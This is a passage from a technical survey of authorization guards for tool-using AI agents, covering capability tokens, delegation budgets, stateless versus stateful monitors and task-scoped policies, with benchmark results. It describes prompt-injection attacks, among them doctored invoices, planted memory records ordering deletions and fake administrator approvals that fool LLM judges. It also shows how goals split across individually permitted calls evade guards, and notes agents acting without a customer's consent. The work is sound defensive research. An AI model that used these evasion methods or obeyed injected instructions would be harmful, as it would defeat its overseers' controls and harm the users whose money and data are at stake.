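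The third condition does most to stop the theft of 450 through a doctored invoice. The trusted sources are the user's request and the data fields the policy's author has selected. A thief's account number that appears only in the text of an invoice fails the check. A new supplier's account number also fails, unless the employee types it herself or the company keeps it in one of those fields.

A refusal lowers the trust score much more than a normal outcome raises it. With the default settings, an agent starts at 0.8, each refusal removes 30% of its score, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. One refusal lowers the score to 0.56, too low for `send_money`, and by this formula the agent needs 79 normal outcomes to qualify again. An attacker who provokes a single refused call could therefore temporarily stop the assistant from paying anyone. After a third refusal,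 AgentCap revokes all the agent's tokens and puts the agent in the sandbox.

None of the thirteen fields contains the recipient or the amount. The recipient who gets paid is the one the engine checked because the MCP wrapper, which is trusted software, requests a token for each specific call. The policy language also has no field for a maximum payment, so the assistant's limit of 500 would need a separate rule.

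AgentCap also includes an analyzer that checks a policy before anyone uses it. It lists which pairs of capabilities an agent could hold together, looks for combinations that would let an agent read sensitive data and send it out, and checks that legitimate workflows remain possible. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, it classified all 28 pairs and found that the policy prohibited six. It also found that no agent could obtain `delete_customer`, because the prerequisite rule contradicted the combination rule. After a similar fault in a banking policy was corrected, the analyzer found that all six declared workflows were possible and that no pair of capabilities allowed data theft.

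### Delegation and shared budgets

An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session. Let a be the action, r the resource, b the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further times that agents may delegate the token. With primes for the child's values, AgentCap requires:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Consider a supervisor agent with a more generous token than the sample policy would issue:

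| Holder | Calls allowed | Expiry | Remaining depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 4 | 10:01:00 | 2 |
| Worker | 3 | 10:00:40 | 1 |
| Worker's helper | 2 | 10:00:20 | 0 |

All three tokens permit the same action on the same resource. AgentCap would reject a worker's token that allowed five calls as malformed, and the helper cannot delegate its token. When the helper makes a call, the gateway follows the chain back to the supervisor's token and checks every signature and limit on the way. Revoking the worker's token also disables the helper's.

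This rule is less flexible than macaroons, which let the holder narrow the resource itself. The supervisor cannot restrict a general transfer token to transfers to the paper supplier, because r′ must equal r.

The rule also compares each child only with its parent. Suppose the supervisor delegates to two workers and allows each four calls. Both tokens satisfy the rule, since 4 ≤ 4. If each token has its own counter, the three agents can make twelve payments between them, although the policy engine authorized four. With a limit of 500 per payment, the possible total rises from 2,000 to 6,000. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao promise that a child cannot exceed its parent's authority, which is true of each child separately, but they describe no step that deducts a child's calls from the parent's allowance. In their delegation tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a token or use it in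 an unrelated session, but those tests do not address this case.

The missing condition is simple to write down. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires an agent's budget to cover its own costs plus the budgets of all its children:

c + B₁ + B₂ + … ≤ B

Here c is what the agent uses directly, B₁, B₂ and so on are its children's budgets, and B is its own. An agent without children stays within its budget by assumption. If each child and its descendants together stay within that child's budget, the parent and all its descendants use at most c + B₁ + B₂ + …, which is no more than B. Repeating the argument up the tree proves that the top agent's budget limits the total used by all the agents. With four calls, the supervisor could give two to one worker and one to another, and keep one.

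Several systems enforce such a rule. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, reserves a sub-agent's limits from the parent's remaining budget. *Concordat* (2026) deducts the child's share from the parent's budget at each delegation. Its version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own budget by delegating a negative amount. *AIP* (2026), an identity protocol for agents, instead sets a separate ceiling for each token, and the surrounding software has to track the total.

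Crashes make spending harder to track. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) gives the example of a controller that gets no response from a worker, assumes it has crashed and refunds its allowance to the parent. If the worker's payment did go through, the parent can spend the same money again. The paper's solution is to record a reservation in durable storage before sending the call.

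### How well AgentCap worked

Besides GPT-5.4, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the older GPT-4o, on which some attacks still worked:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without a guard | With AgentCap | Loss of utility on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
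| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance, but the fall in attack success is far too large for that. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand from the tool definitions and the descriptions of the user tasks, then froze them before the tests. The policies contain nothing about particular attack texts. The utility figures are probably higher than a company would get, though, because it would have to write its rules without knowing what its employees will ask for.

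The same caution applies to the comparison with Progent, which has a language model write a policy for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent completed 68.04% of clean tasks and AgentCap 78.35%. Under attack, Progent completed 59.64% and AgentCap 74.88%, and Progent also let more attacks through. Progent's policies often limited arguments to values the model had anticipated, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. AgentCap had the advantage of human authors who knew the tasks.

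The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o fell into three groups. Some aimed only to make the model write certain text, which no guard on tool calls can prevent. Others changed an argument whose origin the policy did not check. The rest changed an argument that the policy did check, but the attacker's value came through a data field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. A more careful policy author could have prevented the last two groups, but only by noticing the right argument or field in advance.

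### Single-use permissions in ToolFence

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, put the arguments into the capability itself. Before the agent starts, a separate language model that sees only the user's request and trusted tool definitions draws up a list of capabilities. Each one specifies a tool, its effect, the number of uses and a rule for every argument. An argument may have to match a value in the request or a trusted record, or it may have to come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool. The agent can choose harmless arguments freely. (CaMeL, another defence, uses "capability" for something else, a tag attached to a piece of data.)

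The option to take a value from a named source helps when the employee doesn't know her supplier's account number. If she asks the assistant to pay the recipient named in a bill, the capability can require the recipient to come from that bill. An email with a different account number then can't change the recipient, but the capability would still accept a false number in the bill.

A payment capability normally allows one use. ToolFence reserves that use before the call runs. If the payment succeeds, the use is gone, and if the payment service confirms that no payment was made, ToolFence restores it. When the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved until someone establishes what happened, which avoids the mistaken refund in the crash example. An identical second payment fails because no uses remain.

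Li and colleagues measured what each restriction adds. They collected 285 unauthorized calls and 227 legitimate ones, and tightened the permissions in four steps. The table shows the share of unauthorized calls that each version accepted:

| Restrictions | AgentDojo Banking | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tool only | 89.29% | 89.05% |
| Also the source of arguments | 84.52% | 79.60% |
| Also the stage of the task | 45.24% | 39.80% |
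| Also the number of uses | 5.95% | 0% |

No version refused a legitimate call. The large drop in the last row partly reflects the choice of test cases, since Li and colleagues had added repeated calls to the collection, and the limit on uses blocked 113 of the 285. Five unauthorized calls got through, all from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Checking where a value came from can't catch these calls, because the account came from the user.

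On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to 0% and clean utility from 66.3% to 64.3%. It was much less effective on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers spread their instructions over several records that the agent reads during a long task. Attack success there fell from 76.3% to 29.4%. When the agent needs a permission that the original list lacks, ToolFence asks another language model whether to grant it, and a patient attacker can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task. Removing these extra grants would greatly reduce utility. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench, removing them reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the rate with no defence.

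### A token the model should respect and a token the runtime checks

A developer could also put a token in the prompt and tell the model not to make dangerous calls without one. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) compares this with a check in the runtime, the software that executes the tools. The test agent manages files and has a tool for deleting them. An attacker plants a record in the agent's memory that claims special authority and orders a deletion.

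In one test, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted the forbidden deletion every time, GPT-4.1-mini did so in 99.4% of trials, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. The runtime check blocked every attempt because the calls had no valid token. As with Uppala's written lists of permitted tools, how well the prompt worked on its own depended on the model.

Leong then ran 1,350 trials in a sandbox with real files and three models: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 750 of them, the software rejected a forged, altered, replayed or unsigned record before the model could read it. In the other 600, the runtime withheld any tokens from the model and checked the file path in each deletion call against them. The models tried 83 times to delete something outside a token's range, and every attempt failed. Leong notes that the results confirm that deterministic code works as intended, but do not estimate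 how it would fare against an attacker who adapts.

Of those attempts, 34 went through a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to another location. The token covered a folder for temporary files, and a link in that folder led to the project's own files. An earlier version of the check, which examined only the text of the path, would have allowed all 34. The improved version followed the link first. Hardy's capability referred directly to a file, so this problem could not arise. It can arise when a token identifies a file by its path, because the path may lead to a different file than its text suggests.

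The runtime check could not prevent deletions inside the permitted folder. When a validly signed record contained a malicious request to delete temporary files and the runtime held a token for that folder, the deletion went ahead in 31 of 42 trials. The token was genuine and covered the file, but the user had not asked for the deletion.

### Giving an agent a tool and authorizing a call

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) criticizes a more common practice, also called "capability gating", which involves no tokens and means choosing which tools an agent can see. It examines the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents (LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit). All three let developers limit the tools, but by default none had a mandatory check on whether the values in a particular call were permitted.

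In a demonstration with LangChain, the model proposes to change a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain makes the change in a mock payment system because the tool exists and the argument is a well-formed account name, so the model's proposal in effect also serves as permission for the change.

The same objection applies to a token whose scope is too wide. Stripe's restricted keys, for example, limit which kinds of operation a program can perform, but Mellafe Zuvic notes that they do not authorize individual transactions. A signed token that permits "refunds" lets the model choose the amount and the recipient. Signing and expiry do not limit these arguments, so either the token must restrict them, as ToolFence's capabilities do, or another rule must.

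Mellafe Zuvic's own guard, ScopeGate, uses rules instead of tokens. It checks that the tool is on a list, that sensitive arguments have approved values and that any payment is below a ceiling. Calls with side effects may also need an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request. ScopeGate rejects all other calls, including any that cause an error in the guard. Testing showed that an early version accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number" because a simple comparison with the ceiling did not reject it.

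The corrected guard refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. It also refused all 29 unauthorized calls from a language model that could read the reason for each refusal and try again over 40 rounds. The approved values must come from people, never from a model, so ScopeGate is rigid in the same way as a list of known suppliers.

### What the guard has to remember

A guard can check a token's signature, expiry time, recipient and maximum payment using only the token, the call and the clock, so these checks are stateless regardless of the cryptography. If the finance assistant holds a macaroon for payments of up to 500 to one supplier, a tenth payment of 450 satisfies the caveats just as the first did, because the guard doesn't track the total, which is now 4,500. ScopeGate's ceiling also applies to each payment separately. Its decision procedure only requires an idempotency key to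 be present, so the payment service has to store the keys it has already received.

A limit on the number of calls, however, cannot be enforced from the token alone. An AgentCap token contains a signed initial allowance that never changes, and every copy of the token contains the same allowance, so the gateway must keep its own count of the calls made. To enforce prerequisites and forbidden combinations, the policy engine must know which tokens the agent already holds, and the trust score depends on earlier refusals. All of these rules are stateful, as are ToolFence's task stages and single-use permissions.

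AgentCap tracks some of what an agent has done, but none of its seven conditions counts the payment tokens the engine has already issued in the session, and no field records the amounts. An agent that has used its one permitted call can therefore request another token and pay the same trusted recipient again, as long as the conditions still hold.

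## Why a rule without memory cannot stop a goal split across permitted calls

The finance assistant's limit of 500 per payment has the same weakness as the supplier macaroon, because neither accounts for earlier calls. A short proof shows which policies such rules can enforce exactly.

### What a stateless rule admits

A guard's decision can depend on the proposed call, c, and on the history, h, which consists of the agent's earlier calls and their results. The call includes its arguments and any attributes the guard looks up, such as the employee's department. If D(h, c) is the decision, the guard is stateless when

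D(h, c) = D(h′, c)

for every call c and every pair of histories h and h′. Since the history makes no difference, a fixed set P of permitted calls describes everything the guard does. It permits any call in P and refuses all others.

Suppose P contains only two calls, a and b. The guard permits a at the start of a run, and it still permits a after b or after a hundred other calls. The agent can therefore produce the sequences a, b, aa, ab, ba, bb, aab and so on. In general, a stateless guard admits every sequence of calls from P, in any order and number. Mathematicians write this set of sequences as P*. (If the rules also test the time of day, each call must come at a permitted hour, but within those hours the agent can repeat and reorder calls freely.)

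Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, describes a memoryless monitor as a machine with only one state, so it cannot record what has happened. He ranks monitors by how much of the history they retain, from memoryless monitors at the bottom to those that keep the full history at the top. He proves that a monitor that can distinguish more histories can enforce more policies.

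Let G be the set of traces that the company would accept. The guard is exact if it admits all of these traces and no others, so that P* = G. Let N be the set of calls that appear in at least one acceptable trace. A stateless guard that never blocks legitimate work must permit every call in N, so it admits every sequence in N*. If any of those sequences is unacceptable, no stateless guard can be exact, because it must either block some legitimate work or admit a violation.

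Some policies meet this condition. If the assistant must never open another department's files, every violation includes a call that no legitimate task needs, and the guard can refuse that call. For other policies, adding a second stateless guard changes little. The agent can then make only the calls that both guards permit, but these also form a fixed set, so the same proof applies.

### A salary figure and six payments

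Suppose the Purchasing department keeps a file of its staff's salaries. The employee needs it to prepare the annual budget, and the assistant may read it because the file belongs to her department. On another day, she asks the assistant to tell an outside partner the value of a contract. The assistant reads the contract and emails the partner, "The figure is 62,000." Both tasks are legitimate, so the guard must permit reading the salary file and sending that email.

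Suppose an injected instruction makes the assistant read the salary file and send the partner exactly the same sentence, but 62,000 is now a colleague's salary. Both calls also occur in legitimate tasks, so any stateless guard that allows those tasks also allows the leak. The guard could prevent the leak only by refusing one of the two calls, which would also block a legitimate task.

The payment limit fails even with a single kind of call. Suppose the company wants the assistant to spend no more than 2,000 a day. Six payments of 500 total 3,000, but each is within the limit on single payments. A lower limit only increases the number of payments an attacker needs. With a limit of L per payment and a daily budget of B, the agent exceeds the budget once it makes more than B/L payments of the maximum size, which means five payments if the limit is 500 and 21 if it is 100. A limit of 100 would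 also block the paper supplier's invoice for 180.

### What can link the calls

A compositional violation occurs when a whole trace, or several traces together, break a policy although the guard permitted every call. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls these violations compositional authorization failures and groups them by the kind of policy they break: intent, purpose, provenance, consent or delegation. Grouping them by what links the calls is also useful to someone designing a guard, because the link determines what the guard has to record.

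| Link | Example | What the guard would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow | The assistant reads the salary file and emails a figure from it | Which data influenced the email |
| Quantity | The assistant makes six payments of 500 | The total it has already paid |
| Order | The assistant makes a payment before the employee approves it | Whether she has approved it yet |
| Delegation | The assistant reads the salaries and passes them to a helper agent, which emails them | What the assistant read before it delegated the work |
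| Separate runs | The assistant's replies to a partner vary with something confidential | How it replies in other runs |

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a file reader and a web client that each pass their own security checks but together let an agent read an internal document and post it to an outside server. In another of its examples, the violation stays inside the organisation. An agent plans with the results of a database query, which sends confidential data to a planning tool that has only the protections required for less sensitive data. Schneider and colleagues propose checking a session's tools as a group before any of them runs.

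*Concordat*'s main example of an order violation is an airline's customer-service agent, which must describe any change to a booking and get the customer's explicit "yes" before making it. An impatient customer who tells the agent to stop asking and get on with it has not said yes, but a model trained to be helpful may treat the remark as permission. The call that cancels the booking looks the same whether or not the customer agreed.

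Delegation can defeat even a guard that keeps a record of earlier calls. If the assistant reads the salary file and a helper agent sends the email, neither agent's trace contains both calls, so a guard that keeps a separate record for each agent will miss the leak unless it combines the records. Delegation can also let agents exceed a limit on quantity, as with the two AgentCap workers who could each make four payments from an allowance of four.

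Some violations that span separate runs can be detected with a longer memory. A counter that resets with each session misses six payments made in six sessions, but a daily counter would catch them. Pandey and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when someone is free but not why she is busy. The assistant offers one free slot when her calendar contains an ordinary meeting and a different one when that meeting is a confidential interview. Each offer is acceptable by itself, but the choice of slot depends on why she is busy. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time can't detect such a violation without also flagging acceptable runs.

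They divide their five kinds of policy into eight classes of failure and compare monitors with access to progressively more information. A monitor that approves tools one at a time, with access only to the current action, covers none of the eight. Each additional kind of record, such as the user's intent, the sources of data or a running total of what the agent has disclosed, lets a monitor cover more classes.

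### How often an attack needs several tools

In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) searched for security flaws in 20 open-source agent applications with a total of 998 tools. All were GitHub projects with at least 2,000 stars that supported tasks involving several tools. They confirmed 365 distinct vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications, and 302 of these (83%) required several tools. In their introductory example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a script, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's code run on the user's machine.

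The result is good evidence that developers miss most of these flaws if they test tools one at a time, but it does not show that stateless rules would miss 83% of attacks. The study covered only five technical kinds of flaw, such as running an attacker's commands or inserting code into a database query, so it did not count leaked salaries or excessive spending. A strict rule on the last call's arguments might stop some of the attacks, for instance by refusing to run any command that is not on a list. A malicious user could trigger 225 of the 365 flaws directly, while the other 140 involved hostile material from elsewhere.

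Other research finds the same pattern. *STAC* (2025) collects 483 validated cases in which a series of tool calls that each look harmless leads to harm. Schneider and colleagues cite a documented attack that extracted private data from an agent's memory across MCP servers.

### The argument and its objections

The case against stateless rules has three premises:

1. The guard decides each call without using the agent's history.
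2. The guard permits every call that some legitimate task needs.
3. Some sequence of those calls breaks the company's policy.

An agent can therefore complete the forbidden sequence without a refusal. Avoiding this conclusion requires giving up a premise. A company can always give up the second premise by accepting that some work will fail, for instance by banning all email to outside partners. The other proposals try to keep the assistant fully useful.

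More specific rules about a call's arguments can often stop a split goal by blocking a call that the harmful sequence needs but no legitimate task does. For instance, a list of approved recipients stops payments to a thief's account without any memory of earlier calls, and a filter could block emails that mention a colleague's name next to a salary. But these rules fail when every call in the sequence could also be part of a legitimate task. The filter can't block "The figure is 62,000" without also blocking legitimate emails that say the same thing, and the recipient list can't stop six payments to an approved supplier.

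Finer matching also fails when nobody knows the right argument in advance. In the refund example from Tiffany and colleagues, the agent learns the recipient and amount only by reading the transaction history, so a rule written before the run must either permit a wide range of payments or risk blocking the refund. Their system, Sapien, solves this with stateful rules, which can refer to the results of earlier calls.

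A developer could instead keep the rules simple and store the history in an attribute. Suppose the guard looks up `paid_today` and permits a payment only if `paid_today + amount <= 2000`. The rule compares a few values, like any other ABAC rule, and it stops the fifth payment of 500. But it works because something updates `paid_today` after each payment. The guard's decision depends on earlier calls, so the guard is no longer stateless under the definition. A guard that tests the account balance is not stateless either, since each payment changes the balance.

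*NOMOS* (2026) uses this approach. It converts a company's written policies into rules and checks each proposed call against facts gathered from tool results and the user's messages. It never relies on the model's own claims, since a manipulated model could falsely report that it had paid nothing today.

Pandey and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-30B a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose overall. Without a guard, it exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each individual disclosure was permitted. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose left violations in 20 of 60 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. A guard that kept a running total of disclosures left none, and it did not interfere with any of 120 control runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the size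 of the problem depends on the model.

The company could also rely on its bank to enforce a daily limit of 2,000, so that the fifth payment fails even though the guard permits it. This is a sensible precaution, but it also adds state, kept by the bank instead of the guard. Because the limit covers the whole account, payments that the employee makes herself reduce what the assistant can spend. The limit does not prevent the salary leak.

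The last proposal is to have a language model judge each call. A judge given only the call and its attributes is stateless, however intelligent it is. Random variation in its answers makes little difference. Suppose it permits each legitimate call 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The salary leak consists of two such calls, so it gets through 98% of the time. All six payments get through 94% of the time.

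Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested how much context matters to a judge. He took the final call from each of 123 AgentDojo task plans and made two versions of each case with the same call and instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output in the other. A judge that sees only the call cannot do better than chance. With the context, a judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized version the higher risk score in about 97% of pairs, counting ties as half, while one with 3 billion did so in only 56%.

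A judge that can read the whole trace is stateful and could in principle notice both the leak and the total, but it can also make mistakes. In a separate test, Ray took descriptions of attackers' goals and added a short note claiming an administrator's approval. For eight of eleven judges, the share of attacks they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Stricter judging can also reduce the agent's task success. Ray ran a small agent through all 949 AgentDojo attack cases. With a 3-billion-parameter judge as a guard, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the judge blocked 78% of calls and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 12% of calls and let 30 attacks succeed. All these models are far weaker than current ones, which would probably judge better.

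Even strong judges fail when they cannot see the relevant information. Pandey and colleagues had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judge the scheduling assistant's calls one at a time. Eight of them approved every call in all 30 trials, and the ninth blocked a call in three trials. All nine blocked an openly malicious email every time, so leniency alone does not explain the approvals.

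### What a guard with memory can enforce

Memory does not make every policy enforceable. The standard result comes from a different Schneider, at Cornell University. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered a monitor that watches one run of a program and stops the program when it is about to break a policy. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions:

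1. Whether a run complies depends on that run alone.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens. The conditions arise because the monitor sees only the current run and can't predict what the program will do next. If it allowed a violation that a later step could repair, the run might end before that step.

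The daily spending limit is a safety property because a trace breaks it at a definite payment, and no later payment can lower the total. Basin et al. (2012) note that history-based access-control policies are generally safety properties. The policies that a stateless guard can enforce exactly are a special case, in which a violation can be detected from the last call alone.

One of Schneider's examples, a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file, closely resembles the salary leak. A monitor with two states can enforce this policy. It starts in a state that permits messages and, when the program reads a file, moves to a state that blocks them all. A guard for the finance assistant could do the same by storing whether the assistant has read the salary file. This would stop the leak, but it would also block an innocent email about delivery dates later in the run.

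By contrast, no monitor of this kind can guarantee that the assistant eventually pays every valid invoice. However long an invoice has been waiting, the assistant might still pay it, so no finite trace proves a violation. The guard can refuse a payment but can't make the model propose one. Ray gives the related example of a policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The guard can't take back a payment it has allowed, and if it refuses the payment, it also blocks runs in which the confirmation would have arrived.

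This limit also appears in practice. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a gate that blocks rule-breaking changes to a reservation database. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, succeeded 73.0% of the time without the gate and 75.5% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. Blocking wrong changes did not reliably lead the model to make the right ones.

Adding a deadline turns the invoice policy into a safety property, because a trace in which 30 days pass without payment violates it. The guard still can't enforce it because, as Schneider points out, a monitor that stops a program can't stop time from passing.

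A policy against revealing secrets fails the first condition, because whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. Monitors that aim to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter policy, such as the ban on messages after reading a file, which also blocks some harmless messages.

Even for safety properties, the guard must record the right information about past events. Fong examined monitors that record which events have occurred but not their order or number. This is enough to enforce the Chinese Wall policy, which prevents a consultant who has seen one company's files from opening a competitor's, but not every policy that depends on order. Suppose a policy accepts only the sequences abcd and badc and their prefixes. The monitor's record is {a, b} after either ab or ba, so to accept both sequences it must then permit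 both cd and dc. It therefore also accepts abdc and bacd, which the policy forbids.

Such a monitor can't enforce the spending limit either. Its record is a set, so a second identical payment of 500 to the same supplier leaves the record unchanged. The monitor can therefore permit one such payment or an unlimited number, but not exactly four. If each payment carried a unique time, the record would grow with every payment and the monitor could add them up. Fong warns that such details can make a monitor appear more powerful than it is, so a fair comparison has to fix in advance what counts as an event.

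Ray's version of the result for tool-using agents explicitly accounts for memory. If a guard gets reliable answers to the queries in its rules, it can enforce exactly those safety properties whose acceptable traces it can recognize with its memory. A rule that the agent must send nothing after the user revokes its access requires the guard to remember only whether access has been revoked. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient requires a separate counter for every recipient and day. Before a transfer of v, the guard checks that v plus the amount already sent to that recipient that day is no more than the cap. Schneider expected real security policies to need only modest amounts of storage, and a few hundred counters would be enough for a department that pays a few hundred suppliers.

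## Permissions written for a single task

The argument against stateless rules depends on the guard permitting every call that some legitimate task needs. Under a task-scoped policy, the guard permits only the calls that the current request needs, and the permissions expire when the task ends. If the employee asks for a summary of the month's bills, the finance assistant may read files but not pay anyone. If the hidden instruction in the courier's invoice then leads the assistant to attempt a payment, the guard refuses the call.

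*Intent, Not Just Permissions*, a post by Auth0, which sells login and authorization software, describes one such policy from creation to deletion. A user asks an agent to schedule a meeting with the design team. A language model picks the tools the request needs, in this case only the one that creates calendar events. The application stores a record that links the user, the agent, the task and that tool, and checks it before each call. When the task is finished, the application deletes the record. If the deletion fails, the permission outlasts the task, so an expiry time is a sensible addition.

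Choosing which tools to allow is the hard part. Scheduling a meeting might also involve checking when people are free, booking a room and posting a message. Auth0 considers translating the words of a request into permissions an unsolved problem.

### Three meanings of "intent"

Writers on this subject use "intent" for three different things:

| Meaning | Example | How it can mislead a guard |
|---|---|---|
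| What the user asked for | "Pay the paper supplier's March invoice" | The words may be ambiguous or include text pasted from elsewhere |
| What the model declares | `pay_bill`, in a request for an AgentCap token | A manipulated model can declare a legitimate purpose for a theft |
| What a classifier infers | "The user wants to pay a supplier" | The classifier may misread the request or believe an attacker's text |

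Only the user's request carries any authority. An inference can be useful, but how far to trust it depends on what the classifier read.

### Writing the policy before the agent reads anything

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a prototype from Google that keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy. This model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any other information the developer has chosen to trust. In the prototype, that includes the date, email addresses, and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of files or emails. Ordinary code then checks each call against the policy. An instruction in the body of an email therefore can't change the policy, though it may change which calls the agent proposes.

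For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, what its arguments must look like, and why. When a user named Alice asked for replies to urgent work emails, the policy let the agent send email only from her address, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line, and it banned deletion. The reasons are in plain English so that a person can audit them. The conditions on arguments are regular expressions, a notation for text patterns in which small mistakes are easy to make. For example, a search for `@work\.com` with no end marker also matches `bob@work.com.example.net`.

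Tsai and Bagdasarian wrote 20 tasks for an agent on a Linux computer, such as backing up important files by email, and ran each five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also planted an email in which they asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities.

| Policy | Average tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
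| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca allowed forwarding in only one task, where the user had asked the agent to do whatever her urgent emails requested. Some tasks failed because the agent kept trying an unnecessary step, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and could not find an alternative when that step was refused. The experiment used a single attack and tasks that the researchers wrote, so it demonstrates the idea but does not measure how often attacks would succeed.

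A drawback of the isolation is that the model that writes the policy has less information than the agent will. If a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, the policy model can't determine which tools those tasks need.

### Updating the policy during a run

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change as the agent learns more. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under conditions on its arguments. As in Cedar, `forbid` rules take precedence and the default is to refuse. The main example in the paper goes as follows:

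1. A user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. A language model proposes adding the tools for reading email, looking up the account and posting.
3. The lookup returns the account name `alice`. The model proposes to limit posts to that recipient.
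4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so the guard refuses.

Progent treats the second and third steps differently. Let A(P) be the set of calls that a policy P allows. The guard replaces P with a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that P′ allows nothing that P refused. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If there is one, the update is an expansion and needs approval. The third step passes this test and the second does not. An attacker who fools the updating model therefore can't add a permission without approval, though the approver may be a person in a hurry or a setting that accepts everything.

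With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo (excluding two Travel attacks) and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench, with little effect on utility. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so these results depend on the language model's judgment and hardly test the solver's guarantee.

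Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first policy. When the researchers turned updates off, attacks succeeded in 2.5% of cases. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none succeeded. Expansion reviews would be fairly rare, since only 6% of updates were expansions. Attack text written to influence the updates raised the success rate only slightly, even when updates were approved automatically. On Agent Security Bench, most failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. A rule on arguments is little help if the policy writer trusts the wrong tool. Progent can also be too strict, as Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found when they compared it with AgentCap.

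### Finding the smallest set of existing permissions

Many online services already divide their functions into OAuth scopes, the permissions a user approves when connecting an outside application to an account. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate which scopes a task needs instead of asking a language model. The agent submits a plan of its calls, and the system solves this problem:

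minimize Σ cost(v) · x(v), with every planned call covered by at least one chosen scope

Here x(v) is 1 if scope v is chosen and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of functions that v unlocks. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can unlock more functions than necessary. Suppose a plan has two calls. The narrowest scope for the first unlocks three functions, and the narrowest for the second unlocks four others. Choosing call by call would unlock seven functions, while a third scope that covers both calls unlocks five. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions fall under more than one branch of the scope hierarchy, so such choices are common.

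The user then decides whether to grant the scopes once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope discards session grants when the session ends, but permanent grants still apply to later tasks.

Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and tested whether language models chose a minimal set of scopes for each request. Proprietary models did so for 70–83% of requests and open models for 20–34%. On average, the models' choices unlocked 1.03 to 2.19 times as many functions as necessary, depending on the model and the type of request. The researchers also found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector at the time advertised read-only features but requested scopes that unlocked 50 functions, when 32 would have been enough. Some of the 50 could change or delete email. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on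 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was.

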